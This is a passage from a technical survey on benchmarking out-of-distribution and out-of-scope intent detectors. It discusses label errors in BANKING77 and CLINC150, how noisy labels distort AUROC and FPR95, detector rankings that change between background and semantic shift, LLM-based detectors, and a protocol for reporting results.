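When Ying and Thomas removed all 1,428 queries, their classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4%. This is weak evidence that the labels were wrong. The same type of classifier, using embeddings from the same model, had helped to choose which queries to remove, and they also tested on the trimmed data. Removing queries that a classifier gets wrong raises its accuracy even if every label is correct. They probably also removed some of the hardest valid queries, so the remaining 8,575 are not a clean test set.

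The 3,080 test queries were not checked, so their error rate could differ. Wrong labels in the training data cause a different problem. If a query about a withheld intent has the label of a retained intent, the detector trains on a meaning it is later supposed to flag as unfamiliar.

### Later checks and corrections

Ying and Thomas left manual correction to future work, and researchers still use the original BANKING77 labels. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) mentions the criticism but keeps them for consistency with earlier results. *DeepOpen* (2026) also reports results on the original 10,003 training and 3,080 test queries. The documentation in Larson and colleagues' repository mentions no corrected version of CLINC150.

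CLINC150 labels some queries as out of scope when they fit one of its intents, and assigns intents to others that fit none. *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) used language models to sort the 5,500 test queries into intents or mark them out of scope. The models assigned an intent to 109 of the 1,000 queries labelled out of scope, and marked as out of scope 96 of the 4,500 labelled with an intent. Some of these disagreements came from wrong labels. A request for today's weather forecast is labelled out of scope, although CLINC150 has a weather intent. Five requests to change the name on a credit card account are labelled as PIN changes, and three queries about a lost school report card are labelled as lost bank cards.

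In other cases the models were wrong, such as when they treated a question about a card's cashback rate as a request for a rewards balance. Löwe and Silcock do not count the label errors, so an error rate for CLINC150 can't be calculated from their figures. But the 205 disagreements, which are less than 4% of the test set, would make a useful shortlist for a reviewer.

Some of BANKING77's creators built a new dataset instead of repairing the old one. *NLU++* (Casanueva, Vulić and colleagues, 2022) criticises earlier datasets for relying on untrained crowdworkers and allowing only one intent per query. Four specialists annotated its 3,080 banking and hotel queries, giving each query as many labels as it needed. For example, "Please close my savings account" is labelled cancel, account and savings. Annotators therefore don't have to choose between two overlapping intents, but anyone building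 an OOD benchmark from the data has to decide whether a new combination of familiar labels counts as a new meaning.

### The effect on AUROC

A wrong label affects the ID–OOD comparison only if it puts a text in the wrong half. Let e be the share of the OOD half that is really ID, d the share of the ID half that is really OOD, and A the detector's AUROC with correct labels. Suppose the errors are random, so that the misplaced texts are typical of the group they really belong to. Drawing one text from each half then gives four cases:

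| Text from the OOD half | Text from the ID half | Probability | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really OOD | Really ID | (1 − e)(1 − d) | A |
| Really ID | Really ID | e(1 − d) | 0.5 |
| Really OOD | Really OOD | (1 − e)d | 0.5 |
| Really ID | Really OOD | ed | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives

observed AUROC = (1 − e − d)A + (e + d)/2

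= 0.5 + (1 − e − d)(A − 0.5)

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation (Full Version)* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves the same result for any e and d that add up to less than 1.

If a detector has a true AUROC of A = 0.95, the ID half has no label errors (d = 0), and 14% of the OOD half is really ID, the observed AUROC is 0.5 + 0.86 × 0.45 = 0.887.

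That assumes every flagged BANKING77 label is wrong and every error puts a query in the wrong half. If a builder withholds 27 of the 77 intents, as Zhang and colleagues did, a mislabelled OOD query may actually belong to another withheld intent and so still be OOD. If the errors are spread evenly over the other 76 intents, 50 of which are retained, then e = 0.14 × 50/76 ≈ 0.092 and the observed AUROC is about 0.909.

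The ID half would have errors too. By the same reasoning, d = 0.14 × 27/76 ≈ 0.050, which lowers the AUROC to 0.886. Withholding more intents reduces e and increases d by the same amount, so the AUROC depends on which intents the builder withholds but not on how many. Real errors mostly occur between similar intents, so a split that separates similar intents puts more of the errors across the boundary.

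Random errors shrink the gaps between detectors but keep their expected order. With e = 0.14 and d = 0, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.90 would score 0.887 and 0.844. The gap falls from 0.050 to 0.043, so chance variation can reverse their order slightly more easily.

FPR95 can change more, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts also accepts about 95% of the ID texts in the OOD half. If 14% of the OOD half is actually ID and a detector wrongly accepts 20% of the real OOD texts, the measured FPR95 is 0.86 × 20% + 0.14 × 95% = 30.5%. A perfect detector would have a measured FPR95 of 13.3%.

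### When errors change the ranking

Label errors concentrated on borderline texts can change how detectors rank against each other. In a hypothetical benchmark, 10% of the texts labelled OOD are oddly worded queries that belong to retained intents. Detector A's scores depend on meaning, so it ranks these queries among the ordinary ID texts. Detector B's scores are affected by the odd wording, so it ranks them as more unfamiliar than most ID texts.

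| Detector | AUROC on real OOD texts (90%) | AUROC on mislabelled texts (10%) | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 |

B wins because the benchmark rewards it for flagging supported requests. With random errors, its observed score would have been 0.86.

Menon and colleagues (2016) show that when the error rate varies from item to item, the detector with the highest AUROC on the noisy labels may not have the highest on the correct labels. They also prove that the best possible detector stays best if errors are most common where the true class is most uncertain and some further conditions hold. This doesn't guarantee that two imperfect detectors keep their order, and benchmarks usually compare imperfect detectors.

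### Hand-checked images in NINCO

Research on image test sets shows how common wrong OOD labels can be. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K, a collection with 1,000 classes. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of those classes, even in the background. Among the clear cases, 59.5% were ID in a set of scenes called Places, compared with 2.5% in a set of plants and 20.2% in ImageNet-O. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O from images that a network confidently assigned to ID classes, which favours images that really do contain an ID object.

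Some errors came from overlapping classes, such as "hayfield" in the OOD set and "hay" in ImageNet. Others came from incidental objects, such as a plane in a picture of the sky. In text, classes such as card arrival and delivery estimates also overlap, and a single message can contain two requests. *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* (2023) gives an example from another banking dataset of a customer who wants to close a savings account and transfer the remaining balance.

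These errors can penalise the better model. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong network confidently recognised the oranges in the background, which are an ID class, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for rejecting the image.

When the in-distribution (ID) images were removed from the sample of Species, a set of wildlife photographs, the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) images wrongly accepted as ID fell by 25.6 percentage points for maximum softmax probability and 33.2 for Mahalanobis distance. Random label errors also shrink a better detector's measured advantage, so the unequal drop doesn't prove that the errors were concentrated on particular images.

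Bitterwolf and colleagues then built their own test set, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes. They checked class definitions in reference works and inspected every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. They viewed each image alongside the five ID classes that a network ranked most likely, because nobody can remember all thousand classes. They removed any image with a partly visible ID object and any they could not decide about. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO as a reliable benchmark because of this manual check.

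The clean set was still hard. The detector that did best on average wrongly accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as familiar, because networks often confused them with sea lions. A network trained on more classes, including fur seals, identified 92% of the same images correctly. So a detector can fail on almost every example of a class even when the labels are right.

### A review procedure for text

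Reviewers of an OOD text set need the full list of ID classes, with a definition and a few training examples for each, because a definition alone can be too narrow. In Löwe and Silcock's test, one intent's description covered only asking why an account was blocked, so the model rejected a request to unfreeze an account. Reviewers should not see the original label or any detector's score. With 77 intents, it helps to list the five most likely first, but the model that suggests them should not be related to any detector in the test.

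Each reviewer then chooses one of four answers. These invented messages are for an assistant that supports only transfers and lost cards:

| Answer | Example | What the builder does |
|---|---|---|
| Fits a supported intent | My purse is gone and my card was in it | Puts it in the ID half |
| Fits none | I found the card I reported lost | Puts it in the OOD half |
| Both | Close my account and move the balance to savings | Scores it separately |
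| Unclear | How long will it take? | Leaves it out of the clean subset |

The answer "Both" also covers a message that fits a retained and a withheld intent equally well. If many messages get this answer for the same two intents, the problem is the split, and the builder should change it.

With three reviewers per text, a majority can decide the label. For *FinNLI* (2025), a test of whether one financial statement follows from another, three people with finance backgrounds gave each item a label and a high or low confidence level. The 0.15% of items for which all three chose different labels got no final label.

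Raw agreement can look better than it is. If two reviewers each call 90% of the texts OOD, they will agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree on 91% of the texts, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

If the set is too large to read in full, the builder should first read a random sample from each half to estimate e and d. With 300 texts and an error rate of 9%, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. The builder should then read the OOD texts that every detector accepts, because wrong labels are probably most common there.

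Deleting the texts that every detector misses, without reading them, would make every detector look better. Suppose a detector misses 200 of 1,000 OOD texts, and every other detector also misses 120 of those 200. Reviewers find that 50 of the 120 are really ID. Moving those 50 to the ID set lowers the detector's miss rate from 20% to 15.8% (150 of 950). Deleting all 120 would lower it to 9.1% (80 of 880), because that also removes 70 valid near-distribution OOD texts.

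A review limited to these texts would also miss labelling errors that raise a detector's score. Detector A accepts many of the mislabelled queries and detector B flags them, so they never appear on a list of texts that all detectors accept. Reviewers should also read texts on which the detectors disagree, and texts labelled ID that every detector flags.

The builder should publish the clean subset beside the full set, with the original labels and every reviewer's answer. *NoiseBench* (2024), which covers labelling names in text, provides the same training sentences with clean labels and with six kinds of faulty labels, so researchers can measure the effect of the labels alone. Correcting faulty items instead of deleting them preserves the size of a set. An audit of *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark on what people intend at each small step of an activity, found 32 invalid items. Its creators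 corrected all of them, deleted none of the 3,014 steps and reported how many items needed each kind of correction.

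## Comparing detectors on matched test sets

The ranking of two detectors can reverse when the test set changes. Arora and colleagues (2021) compared the confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa (maximum softmax probability) with the perplexity of a fine-tuned GPT-2. On news texts about unseen topics, confidence had an AUROC (×100) of 78.9 and perplexity 60.2. When the in-distribution data were single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and the out-of-distribution data were full-length IMDb reviews, confidence scored 66.2 and perplexity 97.9. The news test changes the topic within one publication, while the film test keeps the positive and negative labels but changes the length and style of the reviews.

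The pattern held beyond these two tests. Confidence did better than perplexity in both comparisons with held-out classes, and perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 with a new source. A low AUROC for confidence was sometimes the right result. A model trained on RTE, a small collection of sentence pairs, judged 75.1% of RTE pairs correctly and 82.0% of the pairs in a larger collection, SNLI. Its confidence distinguished the two collections with an AUROC of only 45.1, but lower confidence on SNLI would have been unwarranted because the model made fewer mistakes there.

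Arora and colleagues also reproduced the pattern with artificial data, so poor training can't be the whole explanation. They drew points from two bell-shaped clusters in 200 dimensions, one per label, that differed only in their semantic coordinates. When they shifted the background coordinates, only the likelihood changed, as Bayes' rule predicts. When they changed some of 40 semantic coordinates and left 160 background ones alone, confidence generally detected the shift better, probably because random variation in the background coordinates made the likelihood noisier.

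### Eleven detectors and two rankings

In 2023, Chen and colleagues compared eleven detectors on eight tests. Four tests change the background by pairing SST-2 with IMDb, and toxic-comment data from Twitter with Wikipedia comments, each in both directions. The other four change the meaning, using held-out classes from HuffPost's News Category data and AG News, and out-of-scope texts collected in ROSTD and CLINC. Every detector except perplexity uses RoBERTa, either as pre-trained or after fine-tuning on the in-distribution classes.

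| Detector | AUROC, background shift | Rank | AUROC, semantic shift | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, pre-trained | 93.29 | 1 | 74.22 | 10 |
| Nearest neighbours, pre-trained | 92.66 | 2 | 78.72 | 5 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned with a margin loss | 85.45 | 3 | 87.54 | 4 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned with a contrastive loss | 76.71 | 4 | 87.73 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 74.28 | 5 | 61.03 | 11 |
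| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned | 72.58 | 6 | 89.47 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 72.25 | 7 | 88.54 | 2 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 65.47 | 8.5 | 77.78 | 9 |
| Distance from uniform probabilities | 65.47 | 8.5 | 78.52 | 7 |
| Rescaled softmax | 65.45 | 10 | 78.47 | 8 |
| Energy score | 64.90 | 11 | 78.61 | 6 |

The margin and contrastive losses are extra training terms that pull texts with the same label together and push texts with different labels apart. The last three detectors are variants of the softmax score, computed from the same classifier's output.

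Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. With n detectors, and dᵢ as the difference between detector i's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

A ρ of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation. The squared differences here add up to 209.5, so ρ = 1 − 1,257/1,320, or about 0.05. Ranking by FPR95 instead gives about −0.2, and keeping only one of the four softmax-type detectors gives −0.31. These values give no evidence that detectors that are better at detecting a new source are also better at detecting new meaning.

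Most of the disagreement comes from the pre-trained embeddings and perplexity. Among the eight detectors that use a fine-tuned model, the correlation is 0.60. A study that compares only such detectors may therefore find a fairly stable ranking and miss the reversal.

A detector that successfully flags background shift can also reject inputs that the classifier would label correctly. With the threshold set to accept 95% of SST-2 sentences, the pre-trained Mahalanobis detector accepted 0.01% of IMDb reviews and the fine-tuned one accepted 91.28%. Chen and colleagues' scoring treats the pre-trained detector's result as nearly perfect. But Arora and colleagues' SST-2 classifier correctly labelled 92.0% of IMDb reviews, compared with 93.8% of SST-2 sentences, so most of the answers withheld by a detector that rejects nearly all of the reviews would be correct.

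### What fine-tuning removes

Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to information that fine-tuning removes. They saved RoBERTa at several points while fine-tuning it on SST-2, then trained small classifiers to predict from its embeddings how long a sentence was and whether it contained a swapped pair of adjacent words. As fine-tuning went on, these classifiers became less accurate and the detector became worse at flagging IMDb reviews, while accuracy on film sentiment tended to rise. IMDb reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 sentences 19, so losing information about length removes an obvious cue for telling them apart.

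That evidence is only a correlation, but they also tried to preserve the lost information. The most effective method trained the classification layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. It lowered the average FPR95 (here the share of OOD texts wrongly accepted) on background shift from 80.95% to 60.26%, closing about two fifths of the gap to the pre-trained embeddings, but raised it on semantic shift from 33.89% to 41.59%. This supports their explanation, but also shows that a change in training can improve detection of one shift while worsening detection of the other.

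Fine-tuning helps detect texts with unfamiliar meaning because it gathers each known class into a tighter cluster. Before fine-tuning, texts from known and unknown classes overlap in the embedding space. Afterwards, texts from unknown classes tend to lie farther from the known clusters.

The way a detector turns a text into one embedding matters almost as much. RoBERTa produces an embedding for every token, and the main comparison uses only that of a special token at the start of the text. Averaging over all tokens changes the results considerably:

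| Embedding used for Mahalanobis distance | FPR95, background shift | FPR95, semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, first token | 29.90% | 70.68% |
| Pre-trained, average over the last layer | 36.14% | 56.41% |
| Pre-trained, average over the first and last layers | 36.00% | 47.54% |
| Fine-tuned, first token | 80.95% | 33.89% |

On semantic shift, averaging the tokens instead of using only the first closes 23 of the 37 points between the pre-trained and fine-tuned detectors. A comparison that uses only the first token therefore overstates the benefit of fine-tuning. A drawback of averaging is that it merges the tokens before measuring any distance. *AP-OOD* (2026) replaces the average with attention pooling, which can give some tokens more weight than others.

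The trade-off also appeared with BERT and a larger RoBERTa. The fine-tuned Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 on semantic shift stayed between 33% and 35% across the three models. The pre-trained detector's FPR95 on background shift ranged from 30% to 61%, so its success in the main comparison depended a good deal on the choice of model. Also in 2023, Uppaal and colleagues reported near-perfect detection with pre-trained models when the OOD texts came from another domain, a difference that a matched test removes.

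Chen and colleagues' own detector, GNOME, averages the Mahalanobis distances from the pre-trained and fine-tuned embeddings after standardizing each with its mean and standard deviation on ID validation data. Its FPR95 was 36.9% on background shift and 36.1% on semantic shift, the best overall average in the study. It suits a system that should flag both kinds of change. In a test of meaning alone, its sensitivity to background would cause false alarms. With SST-2 as ID, it accepted only 0.04% of IMDb reviews.

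### Why the semantic-shift tests disagree

An average over four semantic-shift sets hides large differences between them. These are the shares of OOD texts wrongly accepted (FPR95) in the 2023 comparison:

| Detector | News Category | AG News | ROSTD | CLINC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.16% | 85.06% | 51.24% | 19.08% |
| Perplexity | 93.50% | 95.78% | 86.99% | 97.40% |
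| Mahalanobis, pre-trained | 90.14% | 87.64% | 31.33% | 73.30% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 58.16% | 64.06% | 1.06% | 12.26% |

The pre-trained Mahalanobis detector missed 90% of the unfamiliar news but only 31% of the unfamiliar ROSTD sentences. Either ROSTD contains a leftover cue, or its change of meaning is easier to detect.

Perplexity had an AUROC of 85.05 on ROSTD but between 50 and 58 on the other three sets, which is some evidence of a cue in ROSTD. Sentence form is a more plausible explanation than length, because ROSTD's OOD half contains opinions and subjective questions, while both halves average seven tokens.

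CLINC is a useful comparison because its out-of-scope queries are also mostly off-topic. Perplexity scored 50.47 there, almost exactly chance, and the pre-trained Mahalanobis detector missed 73% of the out-of-scope queries. A large change of topic is therefore not enough to make a test easy for these detectors. But CLINC's ID queries cover 150 intents and ROSTD's cover only 12, so almost any new subject may look more unusual beside ROSTD's narrow range of requests.

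The fine-tuned detector missed 1% of ROSTD's OOD sentences, which suggests that the change of meaning is large too. ROSTD probably has both an easier semantic shift and a leftover difference in form. To separate them, a builder could score only the OOD and ID sentences that are requests. If the pre-trained detector's AUROC fell sharply from 95.22 while the fine-tuned one's stayed near 100, form would be the likely cause of the difference.

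ROSTD also ranks the detectors more like a background-shift test does. Correlating each set's ranking of the eleven detectors by AUROC with their average ranking on background shift gives:

| Semantic-shift set | Correlation with the background-shift ranking |
|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.52 |
| AG News | 0.05 |
| CLINC | −0.17 |
| News Category | −0.19 |

Removing ROSTD, one of the eight datasets, changes the overall correlation between the semantic and background rankings from 0.05 to −0.19. Both correlations use a corrected score for the fine-tuned Mahalanobis detector on News Category, which Chen and colleagues print as 3.41 although their averages imply 83.41.

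### Detectors that share one classifier

Baran and colleagues (2023) compared eight detectors that can be added to an existing classifier without retraining it, using the same fine-tuned RoBERTa for all of them. On held-out HuffPost headlines, the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 80.1, and ViM, which combines the embedding with the classifier's output, had 79.9. The energy score reached 77.6 and maximum softmax probability 74.2. KL-Matching and DICE did worse than maximum softmax probability, at 62.9 and 58.2.

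The study then tested semantic shift with newsgroup posts about computers, politics and sport, and background shift with reviews from different sites. The detectors' average rankings under the two shifts had a correlation of 0.81, much higher than in the wider comparison. One would expect this because the study included neither perplexity nor pre-trained embeddings.

The changes in ranking involved the softmax baseline. GradNorm, which scores a text by the size of the gradients it produces in the classifier's last layer, and the energy score both beat maximum softmax probability on all six semantic-shift tests and lost to it on all six background-shift tests. GradNorm lost by between 5 and 15 points, and the energy score by about one point or less. Researchers who tested only on the reviews would have rejected both methods.

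Length affected ViM more than any other detector. When the model was trained on short headlines, ViM ranked second of eight detectors on held-out headlines but seventh on IMDb reviews, where its AUROC was 90.6, compared with 99.8 for nearest neighbours. Baran and colleagues suspect that ViM has trouble with long texts when the model has trained on short ones. A test set matched on length would not reveal this weakness, so ViM needs a separate robustness test before anyone uses it on texts of varying length.

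The two 2023 studies differ on how much background information survives fine-tuning. With SST-2 as ID and IMDb as OOD, the fine-tuned nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 72.0 in Chen and colleagues' study and 87.2 in Baran and colleagues'. The first study used a version of SST-2 with 6,920 training texts and the second used one with 43,221, and their training schedules also differed. Benchmark builders should measure each trained model's sensitivity to background instead of assuming that fine-tuning has removed it.

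Baran and colleagues also made nonsense headlines by drawing words at random from those used in each news category. With words from the in-distribution categories, the best detector had an AUROC of only 67.6 at telling nonsense from real in-distribution headlines. With words from the held-out categories, its AUROC was 88.7, higher than the 80.1 for real held-out headlines. Much of the detectors' success on news therefore seems to come from individual words rather than the meaning of the sentences.

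For images, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a test set of unseen classes designed to minimize differences in style and source. They found that detectors responded more strongly to a change of style than to a new class, and that recent methods improved little on maximum softmax probability when only the class was new.

### Sentence encoders in 2026

The older comparisons used models pre-trained to fill in missing words. Many current encoders are also trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, which makes them better suited to detecting new meaning without fine-tuning. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, used one such encoder, MiniLM, without further training. They divided the training queries for each intent into two clusters, drew a boundary around each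 cluster and flagged any query outside every boundary.

With a quarter of the classes known and the rest withheld, Xu and colleagues used MiniLM to achieve F1 scores for out-of-scope queries of 95.0 on CLINC150, 94.5 on StackOverflow (questions about programming) and 94.0 on BANKING77. Replacing MiniLM with SmolLM, a language model six times its size, lowered these scores to 91.0, 45.0 and 64.4, so results can vary widely between pre-trained models. They used some out-of-scope examples to choose the width of the boundaries, which may have inflated their scores somewhat.

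Even among held-out-class tests, the choice of corpus can change the ranking. KNNCL, an earlier method that trains an encoder to pull together neighbouring texts with the same label, ranked second of eight on CLINC150 with an F1 of 93.6, but seventh on StackOverflow with 15.3.

F1 also makes some of these scores look better than they are. If a share p of the test texts is out of scope, a detector that flags everything has perfect recall and a precision of p, so

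F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A detector that flags every message scores an F1 of about 86 when three quarters of the classes are withheld and each class has the same number of texts. The best earlier method in the comparison scored barely higher on BANKING77, at 86.6. With only a quarter of the classes withheld, flagging everything scores 40. F1 would therefore tend to fall as the number of known intents rises, even if the detector worked equally well, though Xu and colleagues suggest that scores fall because the meanings overlap more.

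### Language models as detectors

A language model can also act as the detector. Wang and colleagues give the model a numbered list of the known categories and tell it to return an extra number if none fits. This gives a decision but no score, so a researcher can't vary a threshold or calculate an AUROC. Rewording the prompt may instead change how often the model rejects texts.

Sali and Toraman (2025) tested GPT-4o with half of the intents withheld. The simplest version gave the model only the names of the supported intents and a "fallback" option. Another version added ten example messages per intent. They also built a hybrid in which a small classifier proposes an intent and GPT-4o accepts or rejects it using examples of that intent. They tried three prompts for the hybrid: a balanced one, a sceptical one that leans towards rejection, and a contrastive one that adds examples from the classifier's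 second and third choices.

| Method | BANKING77, OOD recall | BANKING77, overall F1 | CLINC150, OOD recall | CLINC150, overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier with a fixed threshold | 42.5 | 76.7 | 56.0 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4o, intent names only | 66.0 | 69.4 | 82.9 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o, ten examples per intent | 54.9 | 78.7 | 87.1 | 91.3 |
| Hybrid, balanced prompt | 62.7 | 83.2 | 96.8 | 95.7 |
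| Hybrid, sceptical prompt | 84.0 | 86.3 | 99.4 | 91.4 |
| Hybrid, contrastive prompt | 70.7 | 85.8 | 96.4 | 95.3 |

The sceptical prompt was the best of the three on BANKING77 and the worst on CLINC150. On BANKING77, many withheld intents closely resemble supported ones, and the balanced prompt missed 37% of the OOD messages, so a more sceptical prompt helped. On CLINC150, the balanced prompt already caught 97%, so the sceptical prompt could catch few more, and F1 on the supported intents fell from 95.8 to 90.5. These results show that the prompts strike different balances between missed OOD messages and false alarms, but not which prompt best separates OOD messages from supported ones.

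Adding examples raised OOD recall on CLINC150 but lowered it on BANKING77, perhaps because the examples gave GPT-4o more ways to match a similar but unsupported query to a supported intent. Some of the apparent misses on BANKING77 may be correct answers, because the dataset has overlapping intents and wrong labels.

The number of supported intents also affects OOD recall. Sali and Toraman kept the same withheld CLINC150 intents and raised the number of supported ones from 37 to 112. Recall with ten examples per intent fell from 91.0% to 78.1%, while the hybrid's recall with the balanced prompt fell only from 97.9% to 94.9%. The hybrid's GPT-4o prompt covers only one proposed intent, so it doesn't get longer as supported intents are added.

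These scores become outdated quickly. Given only intent names, GPT-4o had an F1 of 71.6 for OOD messages on BANKING77, compared with 33.8 for GPT-3.5 in an earlier study that used a different split and prompt. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The finding that the best prompt depends on the test set may well hold for longer.

More recently, *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, with a RoBERTa fine-tuned on CLINC150's full training set, including 250 out-of-scope queries. Haiku received the names of the intents but no examples.

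| Model | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0% | 58.1% | 89.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no examples | 89.2% | 85.6% | 88.5% |

The near tie in overall accuracy depends on the mix of queries. If a fraction p of queries is out of scope, RoBERTa's accuracy is (96.0 − 37.9p)% and Claude's is (89.2 − 3.6p)%. The two are equal when about 20% of queries are out of scope, close to the 18% in the test set. If only 5% of a bank's messages were out of scope, RoBERTa's accuracy would be 94.1% and Claude's 89.0%.

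Claude's recall is higher than RoBERTa's partly because Claude flags queries more readily. Based on the published recall and F1, RoBERTa wrongly flagged about 0.2% of supported queries and Claude about 3.5%. In 2023, Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned Mahalanobis detector, also built on RoBERTa, caught 87.7% of CLINC's out-of-scope queries while wrongly flagging 5% of supported ones. Much of Claude's advantage might therefore disappear if Rodrigues and Vas gave RoBERTa a better detector and a looser threshold. The out-of-scope queries in both studies are mostly off-topic, so a test with withheld intents could give a different result.

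### A reporting protocol

A fair comparison uses several splits, withholds the same classes from every detector within each split, and reports the result for each split as well as the average. On Baran and colleagues' held-out headlines, nearest neighbours and ViM differed by 0.2 points, and each had a standard deviation of 0.2 across five training runs. All the runs withheld the same news sections, so the standard deviations don't show how much the results depend on which sections are withheld.

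Confidence intervals should reflect the choice of classes too. Rodrigues and Vas calculate theirs with a bootstrap. They resample the test set with replacement 10,000 times, keeping its size the same, and take the range of the middle 95% of scores. To compare two systems, they score both on the same resampled queries and examine the difference. This is a good model for a protocol, except that it draws individual queries. A benchmark of unfamiliar meaning should draw whole OOD classes, each with all its queries, because the aim is to predict performance on other new meanings.

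Suppose two detectors have these AUROCs on five withheld intents with equal numbers of queries (all invented):

| Withheld intent | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Account balance | 95 | 91 |
| Interest rates | 93 | 90 |
| New PIN | 90 | 88 |
| Overdraft | 88 | 87 |
| Found card | 70 | 84 |
| Average | 87.2 | 88.0 |

B has the higher average only because of the found-card intent. If the researcher draws five intents with replacement, that intent is absent from (4/5)⁵, or 33%, of the draws, and A has the higher average in all of those. The data therefore don't establish that B is better. Drawing individual queries would hide this problem, because nearly every draw would contain many found-card queries. Five classes are also too few for a reliable interval. Rotating all the classes through the OOD half helps.

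To find out whether a new benchmark changes the ranking of detectors, the researcher can calculate Spearman's correlation between the rankings on the old and new sets, then recalculate it for each draw to get an interval. The number of detectors limits what this can show, since four detectors have only 24 possible orders and two unrelated rankings would agree perfectly one time in 24. Close variants of one method should count as one detector, as the softmax variants in Chen and colleagues' study show. The researcher should also report differences in AUROC alongside the ranks, because two detectors 0.2 points apart can swap places for no meaningful reason.

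Benchmarks should also report ID accuracy with every detection score. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on messages to three real chatbots. On the gaming chatbot, the method with the best overall F1 caught 95.0% of out-of-scope messages but handled only 41.1% of supported ones correctly. About 68% of the test messages were out of scope, so the overall score rewarded frequent rejection. Similarly, on CLINC150 with three quarters of the intents known, Xu and colleagues' 2026 method ranked first of eight by F1 on out-of-scope queries but last by F1 on the supported intents.

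Accuracy is useful to report both before any rejection, which shows how good the classifier is, and after rejection at the chosen threshold, which also counts as errors the supported texts that the detector wrongly flags. For a language model that only returns decisions, accuracy after rejection and OOD recall are the minimum to report. McNemar's test can then compare two such systems on the same messages, using only the messages that one system gets right and the other gets wrong.

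Results for out-of-scope queries built in different ways should be reported separately. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) follows good practice in setting its threshold on ID data alone and repeating each experiment with ten random seeds. But it adds CLINC's 1,200 general out-of-scope queries to every test set, including the one for BANKING77. Suppose a detector catches 60% of 1,000 queries from withheld banking intents and 97% of those 1,200 general queries. Its combined recall is 80%, which hides its difficulty with unfamiliar banking requests.

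For the bank's assistant, a full report would have separate rows for withheld intents, newly collected requests, minimal edits and near misses from a language model. Another row would give the false-alarm rate on supported requests in unfamiliar wording, at the same threshold. Each row should include the encoder or language model, its version, how it pools token embeddings and the test date, so that later readers can tell whether a difference in results comes from the test set or a newer model.
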